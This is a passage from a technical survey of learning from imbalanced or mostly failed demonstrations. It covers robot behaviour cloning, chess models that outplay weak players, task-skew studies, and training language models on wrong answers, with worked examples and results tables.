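where e and u are the pair's shares of the expert set and the supplementary set. Suppose an operator adds a few labelled demonstrations to the mug log, all closing at 1 cm. Closing at 1 cm then has e = 1 and u = 0.05, so d is 0.95. Closing at 4 cm never occurs in the expert set, so d is 0 and the clone ignores those attempts. The odds d/(1 − d) equal e/u, which is 20 for the good attempts and cancels their 5 per cent share. With an accurate classifier the proportion of failures therefore stops mattering, and what remains is the number of good attempts to learn from.

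Some of the classifier's labels are wrong, however, because good attempts in the supplementary set are also labelled 0. If the supplementary set contains 400 trajectories just like the one labelled expert trajectory, and the classifier samples all 401 equally often, its best output for expert behaviour is 1/401, or about 0.0025. A small error could easily give a poor trajectory a higher output. The weights also favour resemblance to the expert over quality. If the expert always grips a mug by the handle, a competent grip on the rim gets almost no weight, even while the policy still misses the mug.

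ILMAR, Fan and colleagues' method, ranks actions instead. Its network takes a state and two actions and estimates the probability that the first action is better. To train it on pairs of actions, the researchers assume that an expert's action is better than the current policy's action in the same state, and that any recorded action, or the policy's own, is better than a random one. ILMAR then weights each recorded action by the estimated probability that it is better than the current policy's action, and gives it no weight if that probability is below one half. A mediocre demonstration can therefore help early in training and lose its weight later, as the policy improves.

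In the mug example, suppose the policy has learned to close at 4 cm. The ranker compares the expert's 1 cm with the policy's 4 cm in states from the labelled demonstrations and learns that 1 cm is better. Once the policy closes at 1 cm, the ranker should rank the recorded attempts at 4 cm below the policy's action. This works only if the expert visited similar states. The assumption about random actions can also fail, for example if a faulty script reliably did worse than chance.

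ILMAR also uses a check that Fan and colleagues call the meta-goal. After each policy update, it measures how well the updated policy predicts the labelled expert's actions. It then differentiates through the update to find which change to the ranker would have improved this prediction, and adjusts the ranker in that direction.

### Poor demonstrations added to a fixed number of good ones

Fan and colleagues tested these methods on four simulated robots: Ant, Hopper, Humanoid and Walker2d. Each dataset had one labelled expert trajectory and 400 unlabelled expert trajectories. They added 100, 400 or 1,600 trajectories from four partly trained policies, which gives expert-to-suboptimal ratios of 1:0.25, 1:1 and 1:4. Only the share of good data changes, not the amount. The table gives average scores, with 0 for a random policy and 100 for the expert.

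| Method | 80% expert | 50% expert | 20% expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 98.4 | 89.3 | 71.0 |
| DemoDICE | 98.8 | 84.5 | 70.0 |
| DWBC | 65.6 | 67.5 | 75.7 |
| ISW-BC | 97.5 | 96.4 | 77.3 |
| ILMAR | 99.0 | 97.5 | 93.2 |

BC lost 27 points although every good trajectory was still in the dataset, while ILMAR lost fewer than 6. There was enough expert data for near-expert performance throughout, so BC's decline comes from the poor demonstrations mixed in with it.

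DWBC's averages combine good results with Ant and Hopper and poor results with Humanoid. In the 20 per cent mixture it earned 4,674 with Ant, close to the expert's 4,761 and above ILMAR's 4,419, and it also beat ILMAR with Hopper. With Humanoid it earned only 3,671, against the expert's 7,025. The skew cannot be the cause, because DWBC earned even less with Humanoid, 1,337, when 80 per cent of the added data was expert. Fan and colleagues ran the older methods with the settings from each method's publication or code, which may not suit Humanoid.

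Most of ILMAR's advantage comes from the ranking. Without the meta-goal, it still scored 87.8 on the 20 per cent mixture, above every other method. With the meta-goal alone, it scored 58.6, below plain BC, and training was unstable. Adding the meta-goal to ISW-BC raised its return on Walker2d from 1,926 to 3,186, but the gain on Hopper was small.

The weights also tended to rise with the rewards withheld from the learner (rank correlations of 0.79 for Ant and 0.72 for Humanoid). This is indirect evidence that the ranker identifies good actions, because the rewards are for single steps, and an action can earn a high reward now and still lead to a fall. The experiments also go no lower than a 20 per cent share and 400 expert trajectories, so they do not test a log with a handful of good attempts, where there would be little to copy even with perfect weights.

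### Imitators that outplay their teachers

Agreement among demonstrators can be informative even when none of them is labelled as an expert. In chess, a model trained only to predict the moves of weak players plays better than any of them. This is an exception to the usual view, stated in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025), that an imitator is not generally meant to outperform the expert.

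In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained 50-million-parameter transformers on games from Lichess, a free chess site, to predict the next character of the written game record. The models' input did not include the board, the rules or the players' ratings, and the record gives the result only after the last move. Three of the models learned from players rated up to 1,000, 1,300 and 1,500 respectively. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three strengths, and the researchers calculated its rating from the results.

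The models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 reached a rating of around 1,500, but only when the researchers sampled their moves at a *temperature* near zero. A model outputs a probability for each possible continuation. Sampling at temperature τ usually means raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results to sum to 1. If three moves have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 at τ = 1, which leaves probabilities unchanged, the first rises to 0.47 at τ = 0.5 and to 0.90 at τ = 0.1. At 0.001, the lowest temperature in the study, the model almost always plays the most probable move.

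The gain comes from an implicit vote among the players. A model that fits the games perfectly gives each move the average probability that the players give it. When sampled at τ = 1, it therefore earns the players' average reward, as any clone does, and Zhang and colleagues prove that it cannot beat the best player. At a temperature near zero, it plays the move with the most support across the players. Weak players blunder in different ways, so each blunder gets few votes, while a sensible move gets votes from many of them.

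Zhang and colleagues also prove that low-temperature sampling beats the best player if and only if always playing the most common move does. The most common move must therefore be good in enough positions to raise the average. In one case, a single player makes the best move with probability 1 − ρ and otherwise picks at random. Low-temperature sampling recovers perfect play for any ρ below 1, because the random choices add the same probability to every move, so the best move remains the most likely.

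A model can therefore learn good play from a log of mostly bad moves, if the bad moves are scattered. The next table gives the probability of the good move when a position has 30 legal moves and deliberate good play accounts for 5 per cent of the choices.

| How the other 95% of choices fall | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on one wrong move | 0.050 | 0.003 | 0.000 |
| Equally on ten wrong moves | 0.050 | 0.027 | 0.000 |
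| At random over all 30 moves | 0.082 | 0.187 | 0.998 |

The mug log belongs in the first row, so a clone sampled at a temperature near zero closes at 4 cm every time. An ordinary clone lifts the mug in 5 per cent of attempts, and lowering the temperature eliminates those successes. If good choices make up 5 per cent of the data and the mistakes are split equally among several alternatives, there must be at least 20 such alternatives for the good choice to be the most common. A larger log in the same proportions does not change this threshold, although it makes a narrow lead easier to detect.

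The vote therefore helps when the errors vary, as they do among a thousand amateurs, but not when the same error keeps recurring, as it does with a crude script that controls a robot arm or a group of operators who share a bad habit.

The chess games fit the account of scattered errors. Zhang and colleagues used Stockfish to evaluate positions from 100 games by the model trained on players rated up to 1,000. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the model's estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, from 37.8 to 40.0 per cent. Some positions gained more than 5 points, an unevenness one would expect if the vote mainly removes occasional blunders. At the lower temperature, the model chose Stockfish's preferred move 30 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent at a temperature of 1. The most common human move was therefore often not the best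 available, though it was better on average than a random draw from the players' moves.

The model trained on players up to 1,500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that stronger players disagree less, so voting has fewer scattered errors to remove. In positions that occurred more than 100 times, the recorded moves did become less varied as the rating limit rose. In their small classification test, where five simulated experts labelled examples with random errors, the model also beat the best expert when the experts were diverse and the temperature was low. But the chess evidence for this explanation comes from only three models, and a small network that plays without seeing the board might be limited to about 1,500 anyway, however varied its data.

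### When one task outnumbers another

In the mug log and the chess games, good and bad actions appear in the same state. This need not happen under task skew, but Parekh and colleagues prove that a simple enough policy will still favour the common task.

Their proof gives the robot a policy whose average action is θ × s, where s is a one-dimensional state and θ is the only parameter it can learn. Each demonstrated behaviour i has its own parameter θ_i and makes up a share ρ_i of the data. Apart from constants, the cloning loss is the sum of ρ_i(θ_i − θ)², after scaling the states so that their average square is 1 for every behaviour. Setting the derivative to zero gives

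θ = Σ ρ_i θ_i

If opening the drawer needs θ = 1, moving the slider needs θ = −1 and the drawer supplies two-thirds of the data, the robot learns θ = 1/3. This is closer to the drawer's value, but the robot can do neither task. Equal weights would give θ = 0, and the robot still could not do either. The proof thus shows which behaviour a policy will be closer to when it is too simple to represent both, and balancing the data does not remove that limitation.

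For neural networks, they bound the loss on behaviour i by L/ρ_i, where L is the total loss at the end of training and ρ_i is the behaviour's share of the data. With L = 0.03, the bound is 0.09 for a behaviour with a third of the data and 0.21 for one with a seventh. This worst case occurs when all the error falls on one behaviour, and the bound falls to zero if training drives L to zero.

Parekh and colleagues measured the effect with a simulated robot arm. In one test, the arm lifts a block from the left, middle or right of a table. The balanced dataset had 21 demonstrations per position, and each skewed version had 9 for one position and 27 for each of the others. In the other test, a light bulb signals whether the arm should open a drawer or move a slider. The balanced dataset had 15 demonstrations of each behaviour, and skewing changed this to 10 of one and 20 of the other. They trained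 ten policies per dataset. Success on the rarer behaviour fell significantly in all five cases, with p-values from below 0.05 to below 0.001.

Because the total number of demonstrations was held constant, the rare behaviour had both a smaller share and fewer examples. Parekh and colleagues then restored its share by repeating its demonstrations until the behaviours were equally common. They report success comparable to that from the balanced dataset, except for the block on the right, where it was significantly lower. On that reading, 9 or 10 demonstrations were usually enough, and the low share had reduced success. However, the caption of their figure gives the skewed dataset as the baseline instead, which would mean that repetition had not helped, so this result needs caution. A switch often blocks the arm's path to the right-hand block, and they suggest that this position needs more varied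 demonstrations and that repeating the same ones led to overfitting.

### Rare, difficult or just bad

Repetition treats all behaviours as equally hard to learn. Remix, a method from 2024, instead trains a reference policy on the original data, then trains a new policy with more weight on the groups of demonstrations where its current loss exceeds the reference's by the most. When Parekh and colleagues applied Remix to the data with 10 slider and 20 drawer demonstrations, success with the slider rose significantly, to above the level reached with balanced data, but success with the drawer fell.

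Poor demonstrations can also produce a high loss, and Remix cannot distinguish them from rare good ones. With 100 good and 50 poor demonstrations of lifting the block, Remix lowered success at all three positions. In a related test with 60 good and 30 poor demonstrations, it raised the weight of the poor ones from 33 to 53 per cent. A variant with a target loss of zero for every group raised the weight to 50 per cent.

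Parekh and colleagues propose a better target, which is to balance the groups so that each ends up equally far above its own best loss. To find each group's best loss, their method searches for the weighting of the entire dataset that lets a policy fit that group most closely. In the same test, this cut the weight of the poor demonstrations to 6 per cent and improved on Remix for the left and right positions. With the drawer and slider, the choice of method had no significant effect.

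This method needs the demonstrations to be sorted into groups in advance, but it does not need labels for which group is good. Its success with poor data seems to depend on how well the network can fit each group. For lifting the block, the best loss was 1.89 on the poor demonstrations and 1.51 on the good ones. If failures are as easy to fit as successes, as with a script that always closes at 4 cm, the method has no basis for favouring the successes. Parekh and colleagues acknowledge the related limit that accurate imitation does not always mean success at the task.

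### Five demonstrations repeated many times

Resampling did much less for a large pretrained model. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Majority*, trained MiniVLA, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. They built two training sets from ten tasks in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark. The full set has 38 to 47 demonstrations of each task. The skewed set has 46 demonstrations of the most common task and 28, 19, 15, 11, 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5 of the others.

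They sampled each task with probability proportional to n^q, where n is the number of demonstrations for that task. Setting q = 1 keeps the original proportions, and q = 0 makes all tasks equally common.

| Sampling | Average success |
|---|---|
| Original proportions | 26.5% |
| q = 0.75 | 25.1% |
| q = 0.50 | 25.1% |
| q = 0.25 | 27.1% |

At q = 0.25 the rarest task's share of training rises from 3.2 to 7.9 per cent, but the model still trains on the same five demonstrations of that task. Zhu and colleagues conclude that repeated copies lack the variety the policy needs. Their averages cover all ten tasks, so a gain on rare tasks could have offset a loss on common ones. Rebalancing did not come close to making up for the missing examples, since the full dataset gave an average of about 52 per cent.

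To find out why the policy fails at rare tasks, the researchers divided each attempt into the approach to the object and everything after it. On the seven rarer tasks, the policy trained on skewed data was 4.0 times as likely to fail during the approach as the policy trained on the full set, and 1.6 times as likely to fail afterwards if the approach succeeded. They conclude that scarce data mainly damages spatial reasoning, the model's ability to locate the object relative to the gripper.

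The ratios exaggerate the difference between the phases. Approaches seldom failed with the full dataset, so their failure rate could quadruple. Failures after a successful approach were already common, and for the rarest task their rate could have risen by at most about 14 per cent of its original value. In percentage points, the two phases worsened almost equally. On average over the seven tasks, failure during the approach rose from 13 to 44 per cent, and failure after a successful approach from 51 to 81 per cent.

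Zhu and colleagues' remedy, *approaching-phase augmentation* (APA), creates new examples by taking the recorded approach to an object in a common task, replacing the object with one from a rare task, and rendering new images. APA labels these examples with an instruction to approach the object and rewords the original instructions to match. Average success rose from 26.5 to 36.1 per cent, and from 39.1 to 54.1 per cent on a real robot arm with six tasks.

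Unlike resampling, APA gives the model images it has not seen before, so its success supports the view that rare tasks lacked variety. The new wording and the new images had almost no effect when used separately, with averages of 26.0 and 26.9 per cent. Adding six examples per task worked better than adding three or nine. Zhu and colleagues did not create extra examples of the later phase for comparison, so the result does not show that the approach phase was the main weakness.

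### Falling back on the common task

In *Evidence-Guided Counterfactual Learning for Long-Tailed Robotic Policies*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined what a policy does when it handles a rare task badly. They placed two objects on opposite sides of a container and trained policies to fetch whichever one the instruction named. They kept the number of demonstrations for one object fixed and varied the number for the other from equal to a twentieth as many.

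The researchers then gave the instruction for the rare object and measured the probability the policy gave to moving towards the common one. Both this probability and the proportion of attempts that began in the wrong direction rose with the imbalance. Hiding the relevant parts of the image pushed the policy further towards the common object. When they swapped which object was common, the preference reversed, so it did not come from a general tendency to move left or right.

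This result connects task skew with the mug log. If the policy can distinguish the two tasks using the instruction and the image, they occupy different states and their actions need not conflict. Otherwise, they become one state with two recorded actions. At a ratio of 20 to 1, a clone that ignored both the instruction and the image would move towards the common object 95 per cent of the time. The test doesn't separate the effect of the rare task's share of the data from the effect of its number of demonstrations, because a higher ratio also meant fewer demonstrations of that task. With so few examples, the policy may not have learned which parts of the image matter.

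Chen and colleagues designed a training method, evidence-guided counterfactual learning (ECL), to make policies rely more on the image. It works in four steps:

1. Find the 10 per cent of image patches that receive the most attention from both the instruction and the action prediction.
2. Hide those patches and predict the action again.
3. Subtract 0.3 times this second prediction from the normal one, and train the difference to match the demonstrated action.
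4. Give this extra training more weight for rarer tasks, from 0 for the most common to 1 for the rarest.

The subtraction penalizes the policy for whatever it would predict without the hidden patches, so the policy has to base more of its prediction on those patches. The normal prediction and the prediction from the masked image are also trained directly on the demonstrated action. After training, the robot uses only the normal prediction.

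On the skewed LIBERO data, ECL raised MiniVLA's average success from 40.8 to 53.0 per cent, compared with 44.8 per cent for APA and 57.2 per cent for training on the full dataset. Chen and colleagues also report gains for a larger model, π0.5, but they label those results "synthetic" in their table without explaining the term. On two real robot arms, MiniVLA averaged about 26 per cent success on six tasks with ECL, against 17 and 19 per cent with APA.

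On the three rarest simulated tasks, success averaged 23.5 per cent with ECL, 16.2 per cent with ordinary training and 11.3 per cent with APA. Most of ECL's gain over ordinary training came from one task, putting a wine bottle on a cabinet, where success rose from 38.1 to 54.3 per cent. Success at placing the bottle on a rack, which had five demonstrations, rose only from 0 to 2.4 per cent, so better use of the image evidently could not make up for so few examples.

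Some of these differences are smaller than the gap between the two studies' results for the same method. Chen and colleagues measured 40.8 per cent for ordinary MiniVLA training, and Zhu and colleagues measured 26.5 per cent with the same model and demonstration counts. The results also differ for the most common task, which has 46 demonstrations in both datasets but makes up 11 per cent of the full one and 30 per cent of the skewed one. When the skewed data replaced the full data, success on this task fell from 78.9 to 56.7 per cent in Zhu and colleagues' experiment but rose from 56.6 to 68.4 per cent in Chen and colleagues' experiment. The demonstrations of other tasks that were removed may have helped with this task in the first experiment and interfered with it in the second.

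## Skewed data in language models and large robot models

Researchers can rarely afford to retrain a large model many times on different mixtures of data, so the best-controlled evidence about transformers comes from small models. With large models, researchers have mostly tested whether training on records of failure helps at all.

### A shortcut that works for most examples

Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, trained small transformers to predict whether the sum of five whole numbers between 0 and 19 is odd or even. In a chosen share of the training examples, the largest number and the sum were both odd or both even, so looking at the largest number alone gave the right answer. This shortcut is no better than guessing when the share is 50 per cent, but it is nearly always right at 90 per cent.

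The test used 2,048 lists for which the shortcut always gives the wrong answer. The table shows the proportion of 30 training runs in which the model got every test list right at some recorded point. An attention head is the part of a transformer layer that selects which inputs to combine.

| Network | Shortcut right in 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| One layer, two heads | 10% | 10% | 3% |
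| Two layers, one head | 10% | 27% | 53% |
| Two layers, two heads | 0% | 43% | 77% |

The training set always held 16,384 lists, so raising the share that fit the shortcut from 50 to 90 per cent cut the number that contradicted it from about 8,200 to about 1,600. Even so, the two-layer networks learned the true rule more often at 90 per cent.

Chou and Hoang's explanation is that the network first learns the shortcut and soon fits the majority almost perfectly. Examples with almost no error add almost nothing to the gradient, the signal that changes the network's weights. The minority that contradicts the shortcut still has large errors, so it dominates training. At 90 per cent, the minority's gradient was about 17 times as large as the majority's in the network with two layers and two heads. It was about nine times as large in the smallest network, but that network kept using the shortcut,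 perhaps because it was too small to learn both rules.

These measurements are correlations, and they also fit the explanation that skew helped by teaching the network part of the true rule. To find whether a sum is odd, a network must first detect whether each number is odd, and learning the shortcut trains it to do this for one number. In the runs at 90 per cent that later succeeded, the attention output already tracked oddness closely when the shortcut was strongest, with a rank correlation of 0.80 out of a possible 0.87. In balanced runs of the same network, the correlation was 0.29.

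The benefit also depended on the task. With numbers only up to 10, the largest network succeeded in all ten runs even on balanced data. In a harder version using remainders after division by three, no two-layer network succeeded in more than 27 per cent of runs, while a one-layer network reached 50 per cent. Success was often temporary. With stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, 21 of 30 runs of the largest network solved the test at 90 per cent, but 15 of them later lost the solution.

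Every label in this data is correct, but in the mug log most examples show the wrong action for the same state as the five successes. A model that learns the majority well therefore learns the wrong action, and the five successes can't correct this error.

### Skew that changes during training

Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, varied the mixture of training data over time. Their transformer saw four short strings, each followed by either its first or its last symbol, and had to apply the same rule to a fifth string. When both rules were equally common throughout training, only 22 of 100 runs reached 90 per cent accuracy on new strings, and the others mostly memorised the training set. When one rule's share of the data started at 90 per cent and gradually fell to 50 per cent, all 100 runs learned both rules.

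A second experiment, closer to the problem of poor behaviour, trained models on short invented biographies with rules such as "if the name is Bob, the job is builder", which some biographies broke. The share of rule-breaking text stayed at 40 per cent in one training schedule and rose from 5 to 80 per cent in the other, with about the same total amount in both. When the models generated text freely, they broke the rules about as often as the training data did at that point, as one would expect from models trained to imitate their data.

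Bruijns and colleagues then trained both sets of models on rule-following text only. Violations in free text fell almost to zero for both, but on prompts designed to trigger a particular rule, models that saw most of the bad data late still gave rule-breaking answers less probability than models trained on the constant mixture. Since the total share and amount were about equal, the order of the data must have made the difference. The test does not show whether the same holds for models trained on ordinary text.

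### Choosing the common context's action everywhere

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) found the opposite effect of skew in a small reinforcement learning problem they analysed in *Connect the Dots*. They wanted language-model agents to adapt to their environment, and asked what happens when one kind of environment is too common in training.

Their example has two contexts, (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), and two actions. An action's reward is the matching number, so action 1 is best in the first context and action 2 in the second. The first context appears with probability ρ. The policy chooses action 1 with probability

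σ(w₁z₁ − w₂z₂ + b₁ − b₂), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here z₁ and z₂ are the context's two numbers. The weights w₁ and w₂ let the choice depend on the context, while the biases b₁ and b₂ favour one action in both. Write m₁ and m₂ for the log-odds of the best action in the first and second contexts. The expected reward is then

0.4 + 0.2[ ρσ(m₁) + (1 − ρ)σ(m₂) ]

Training follows the gradient of this reward, starting with all four parameters at zero. With ρ = 0.5, the biases stay at zero and the policy learns the right action in each context. With ρ = 0.8, m₁ initially rises at a rate of 0.076 while m₂ falls at a rate of 0.074. For this policy, the contexts are so similar that an update favouring action 1 in the common context favours it 98 per cent as strongly in the rare one.

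The policy soon chooses action 1 everywhere. It then earns 0.56 on average, compared with 0.60 for the best policy, and only 0.4 in the rare context. In Chen and colleagues' simulation, this behaviour lasted through all 800,000 updates of 128 samples each, during which the rare context appeared about 20 million times.

The collapse is temporary in theory. Chen and colleagues prove that m₁ and m₂ both eventually grow without limit, so the policy ends up choosing correctly in both contexts. But for ρ = 0.8, an approximate solution of their equations shows recovery starting only after more than 10¹⁴ updates at the learning rate they used. With a small amount of weight decay, the policy may never recover. In their calculations, policies trained on mixtures of 70:30 or more skewed settled on the same action in both contexts, while a 60:40 mixture did little harm.

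The type of gradient helps explain why a neglected minority can recover in Chou and Hoang's experiment but not here. Suppose the policy gives the right action in the rare context a probability of 0.001. A supervised learner shown the right answer receives a gradient of 0.999 on the log-odds. The reward gradient contains the factor σ(m₂)(1 − σ(m₂)), which is about 0.001, so a policy that almost never tries the right action gets almost no signal to try it more often. A fixed log with labelled good actions could avoid this, because the policy does not have to find them itself.

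### Imitating wrong solutions

Failures can enter training in three ways. The model can imitate them like any other data, imitate them with a label that marks them as failures, or learn to make them less likely.

*Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) tests unmarked imitation in mathematics. The researchers fine-tuned two versions of the language model Qwen2.5-14B on long worked solutions from an open dataset. One version trained only on solutions with correct final answers, and the other only on solutions with wrong ones.

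The version of Qwen2.5-14B trained on failures beat the standard instruction-following version by 31.67 per cent on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. It still trailed the version trained on correct solutions by 5 to 10 per cent across the benchmarks. The researchers found that the wrong solutions often included self-checking and attempts at other approaches. A long solution can fail because of one bad step even when many of its other steps are good.

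This kind of failure is less harmful than closing the gripper at 4 cm. The data resemble a log in which most failed attempts include a good approach, so even plain cloning learns something useful from them. The comparison did not include intermediate mixtures, so it does not show how much harm a growing share of failures does when the number of correct solutions stays the same.

Some researchers correct failures before training on them. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) reports that a common strategy in earlier work is to have a stronger model rewrite or fix a wrong solution, which turns it into a positive example. Other researchers keep the failure and mark it with a prefix before the whole trajectory.

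### Labelling actions in a large robot model

A prefix on a trajectory works like return conditioning, and it marks good early actions in a failed attempt as bad. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, labels individual actions instead. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe its method, Recap, which trains a robot model of the same general type as MiniVLA:

1. Run the robot on a task, record whether each attempt succeeds, and let a human operator take over to correct some mistakes.
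2. Train a value network on all the data collected so far. It predicts how many steps remain until success, and gives attempts that will fail a very low value.
3. Estimate each recorded action's advantage from the rewards over the next few steps and the change in predicted value. Label the action positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold set for that task, and negative otherwise.
4. Train the policy to predict every recorded action given its label. When the robot runs, ask for positive actions.

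The operators' corrections always get a positive label. Amin and colleagues chose labelling partly because advantage-weighted regression discards or heavily downweights much of the data, which makes it a kind of filtered imitation. Labelling lets the model train on both good and bad actions.

In the original mug log, only closing at 1 cm has a positive advantage, so a policy conditioned on correct positive labels closes at 1 cm however rare that action is in the data. Conditioning on a return of 1 has the same effect. When several actions share a label, though, the policy still favours the more frequent ones. Suppose 90 attempts close at 4 cm and never work, eight close at 2 cm and work half the time, and two close at 1 cm and always work. The average success rate is 6 per cent, so with a threshold of zero both 2 cm and 1 cm count as positive. The policy then chooses 2 cm four times out of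 five and succeeds in 60 per cent of attempts.

Recap can also amplify the effect of the label when the robot runs, by raising the ratio π(a | positive)/π(a) to a power β above 1. This would not help here because the ratio is 10 at both heights. A higher threshold would help, because the advantage is 0.94 at 1 cm and only 0.44 at 2 cm. The label for 1 cm would still depend on a value estimated from only two attempts.

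On the real robots, Recap more than doubled successful completions per hour for folding varied laundry and making espresso, and roughly halved the failure rate on some of the hardest tasks. The closest baseline to success-only training is the same pretrained model fine-tuned on demonstrations, all labelled positive. The full method improved on that model, but it also learned from new robot attempts and human corrections, so the gain cannot be credited to the labelled failures alone.

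Comparing training methods on the same robot data gives better evidence about the labels. Amin and colleagues report that labelling significantly outperformed a version of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts the policy directly towards higher-advantage actions. This supports using labels to learn from mixed data with such models, but it does not isolate the effect of the proportion of failures.

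### Training only on mistakes

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, separated the effects of successes and failures more cleanly. In each round, a language model wrote eight answers to each of 1,024 mathematics problems, and a program checked them. One version of the training only raised the probability of correct answers, while another trained only on wrong answers and lowered their probability.

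The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. "One try" is the percentage of problems the model solved with a single answer, and "256 tries" is the percentage it solved with at least one of 256 answers. AIME 2025 is the harder test.

| Training | MATH, one try | MATH, 256 tries | AIME 2025, one try | AIME 2025, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
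| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| PPO, using both | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| Both, correct answers weighted 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Training on failures alone nearly matched PPO's single-try accuracy on MATH and preserved the variety of answers, which training on successes alone reduced. With a second model, Qwen3-4B, training on failures raised single-try accuracy on MATH to 94.0 per cent, while training on correct answers brought no improvement.

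Zhu and colleagues explain this through the gradient on the model's score for each possible next token, a word or part of a word. When a token with probability p appears in a wrong answer, its score falls in proportion to p(1 − p). The score of every other token rises in proportion to p times that token's own probability. If the wrong token has a probability of 0.5 and two alternatives have 0.3 and 0.2, the changes are −0.25, +0.15 and +0.10. The update therefore shifts probability towards the alternatives that were already more likely. A correct answer lowers the scores of the alternatives, including tokens that might also have led to a solution.

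This depends on having good alternatives. Suppose a robot policy assigns a probability of 0.80 to closing at a height of 4 cm, 0.15 to an untried height of 6 cm and 0.05 to the good height of 1 cm. Penalising 4 cm raises the score of 6 cm three times as much as that of 1 cm. New attempts would soon correct this, as with extrapolation error, but a fixed log would not. Zhu and colleagues' models wrote new answers throughout training, so the result does not apply directly to offline learning.

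The skew was also probably much milder than in the mug log. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 63 per cent of the MATH test problems on the first try, and the share of wrong answers fell during training. The two single-sided versions also trained on different numbers of answers, because one used only the correct answers from each batch and the other used only the wrong ones. The experiment shows that a model can learn from failures when it is already fairly likely to produce good answers, but it does not show that failures can replace good examples when those are rare.

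The kind of failure matters as well as the number. In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, Hamdan and Yuret (2025) controlled the number of wrong answers in training on multiple-choice questions, using a model that scores answers with a likelihood ratio. During a critical phase of training, this model improved much more per example when it learned from wrong answers than a model did with ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers alone. Plausible wrong answers had the greatest influence. Training on correct answers did little to make them less likely, whereas training on wrong answers helped the model identify them.
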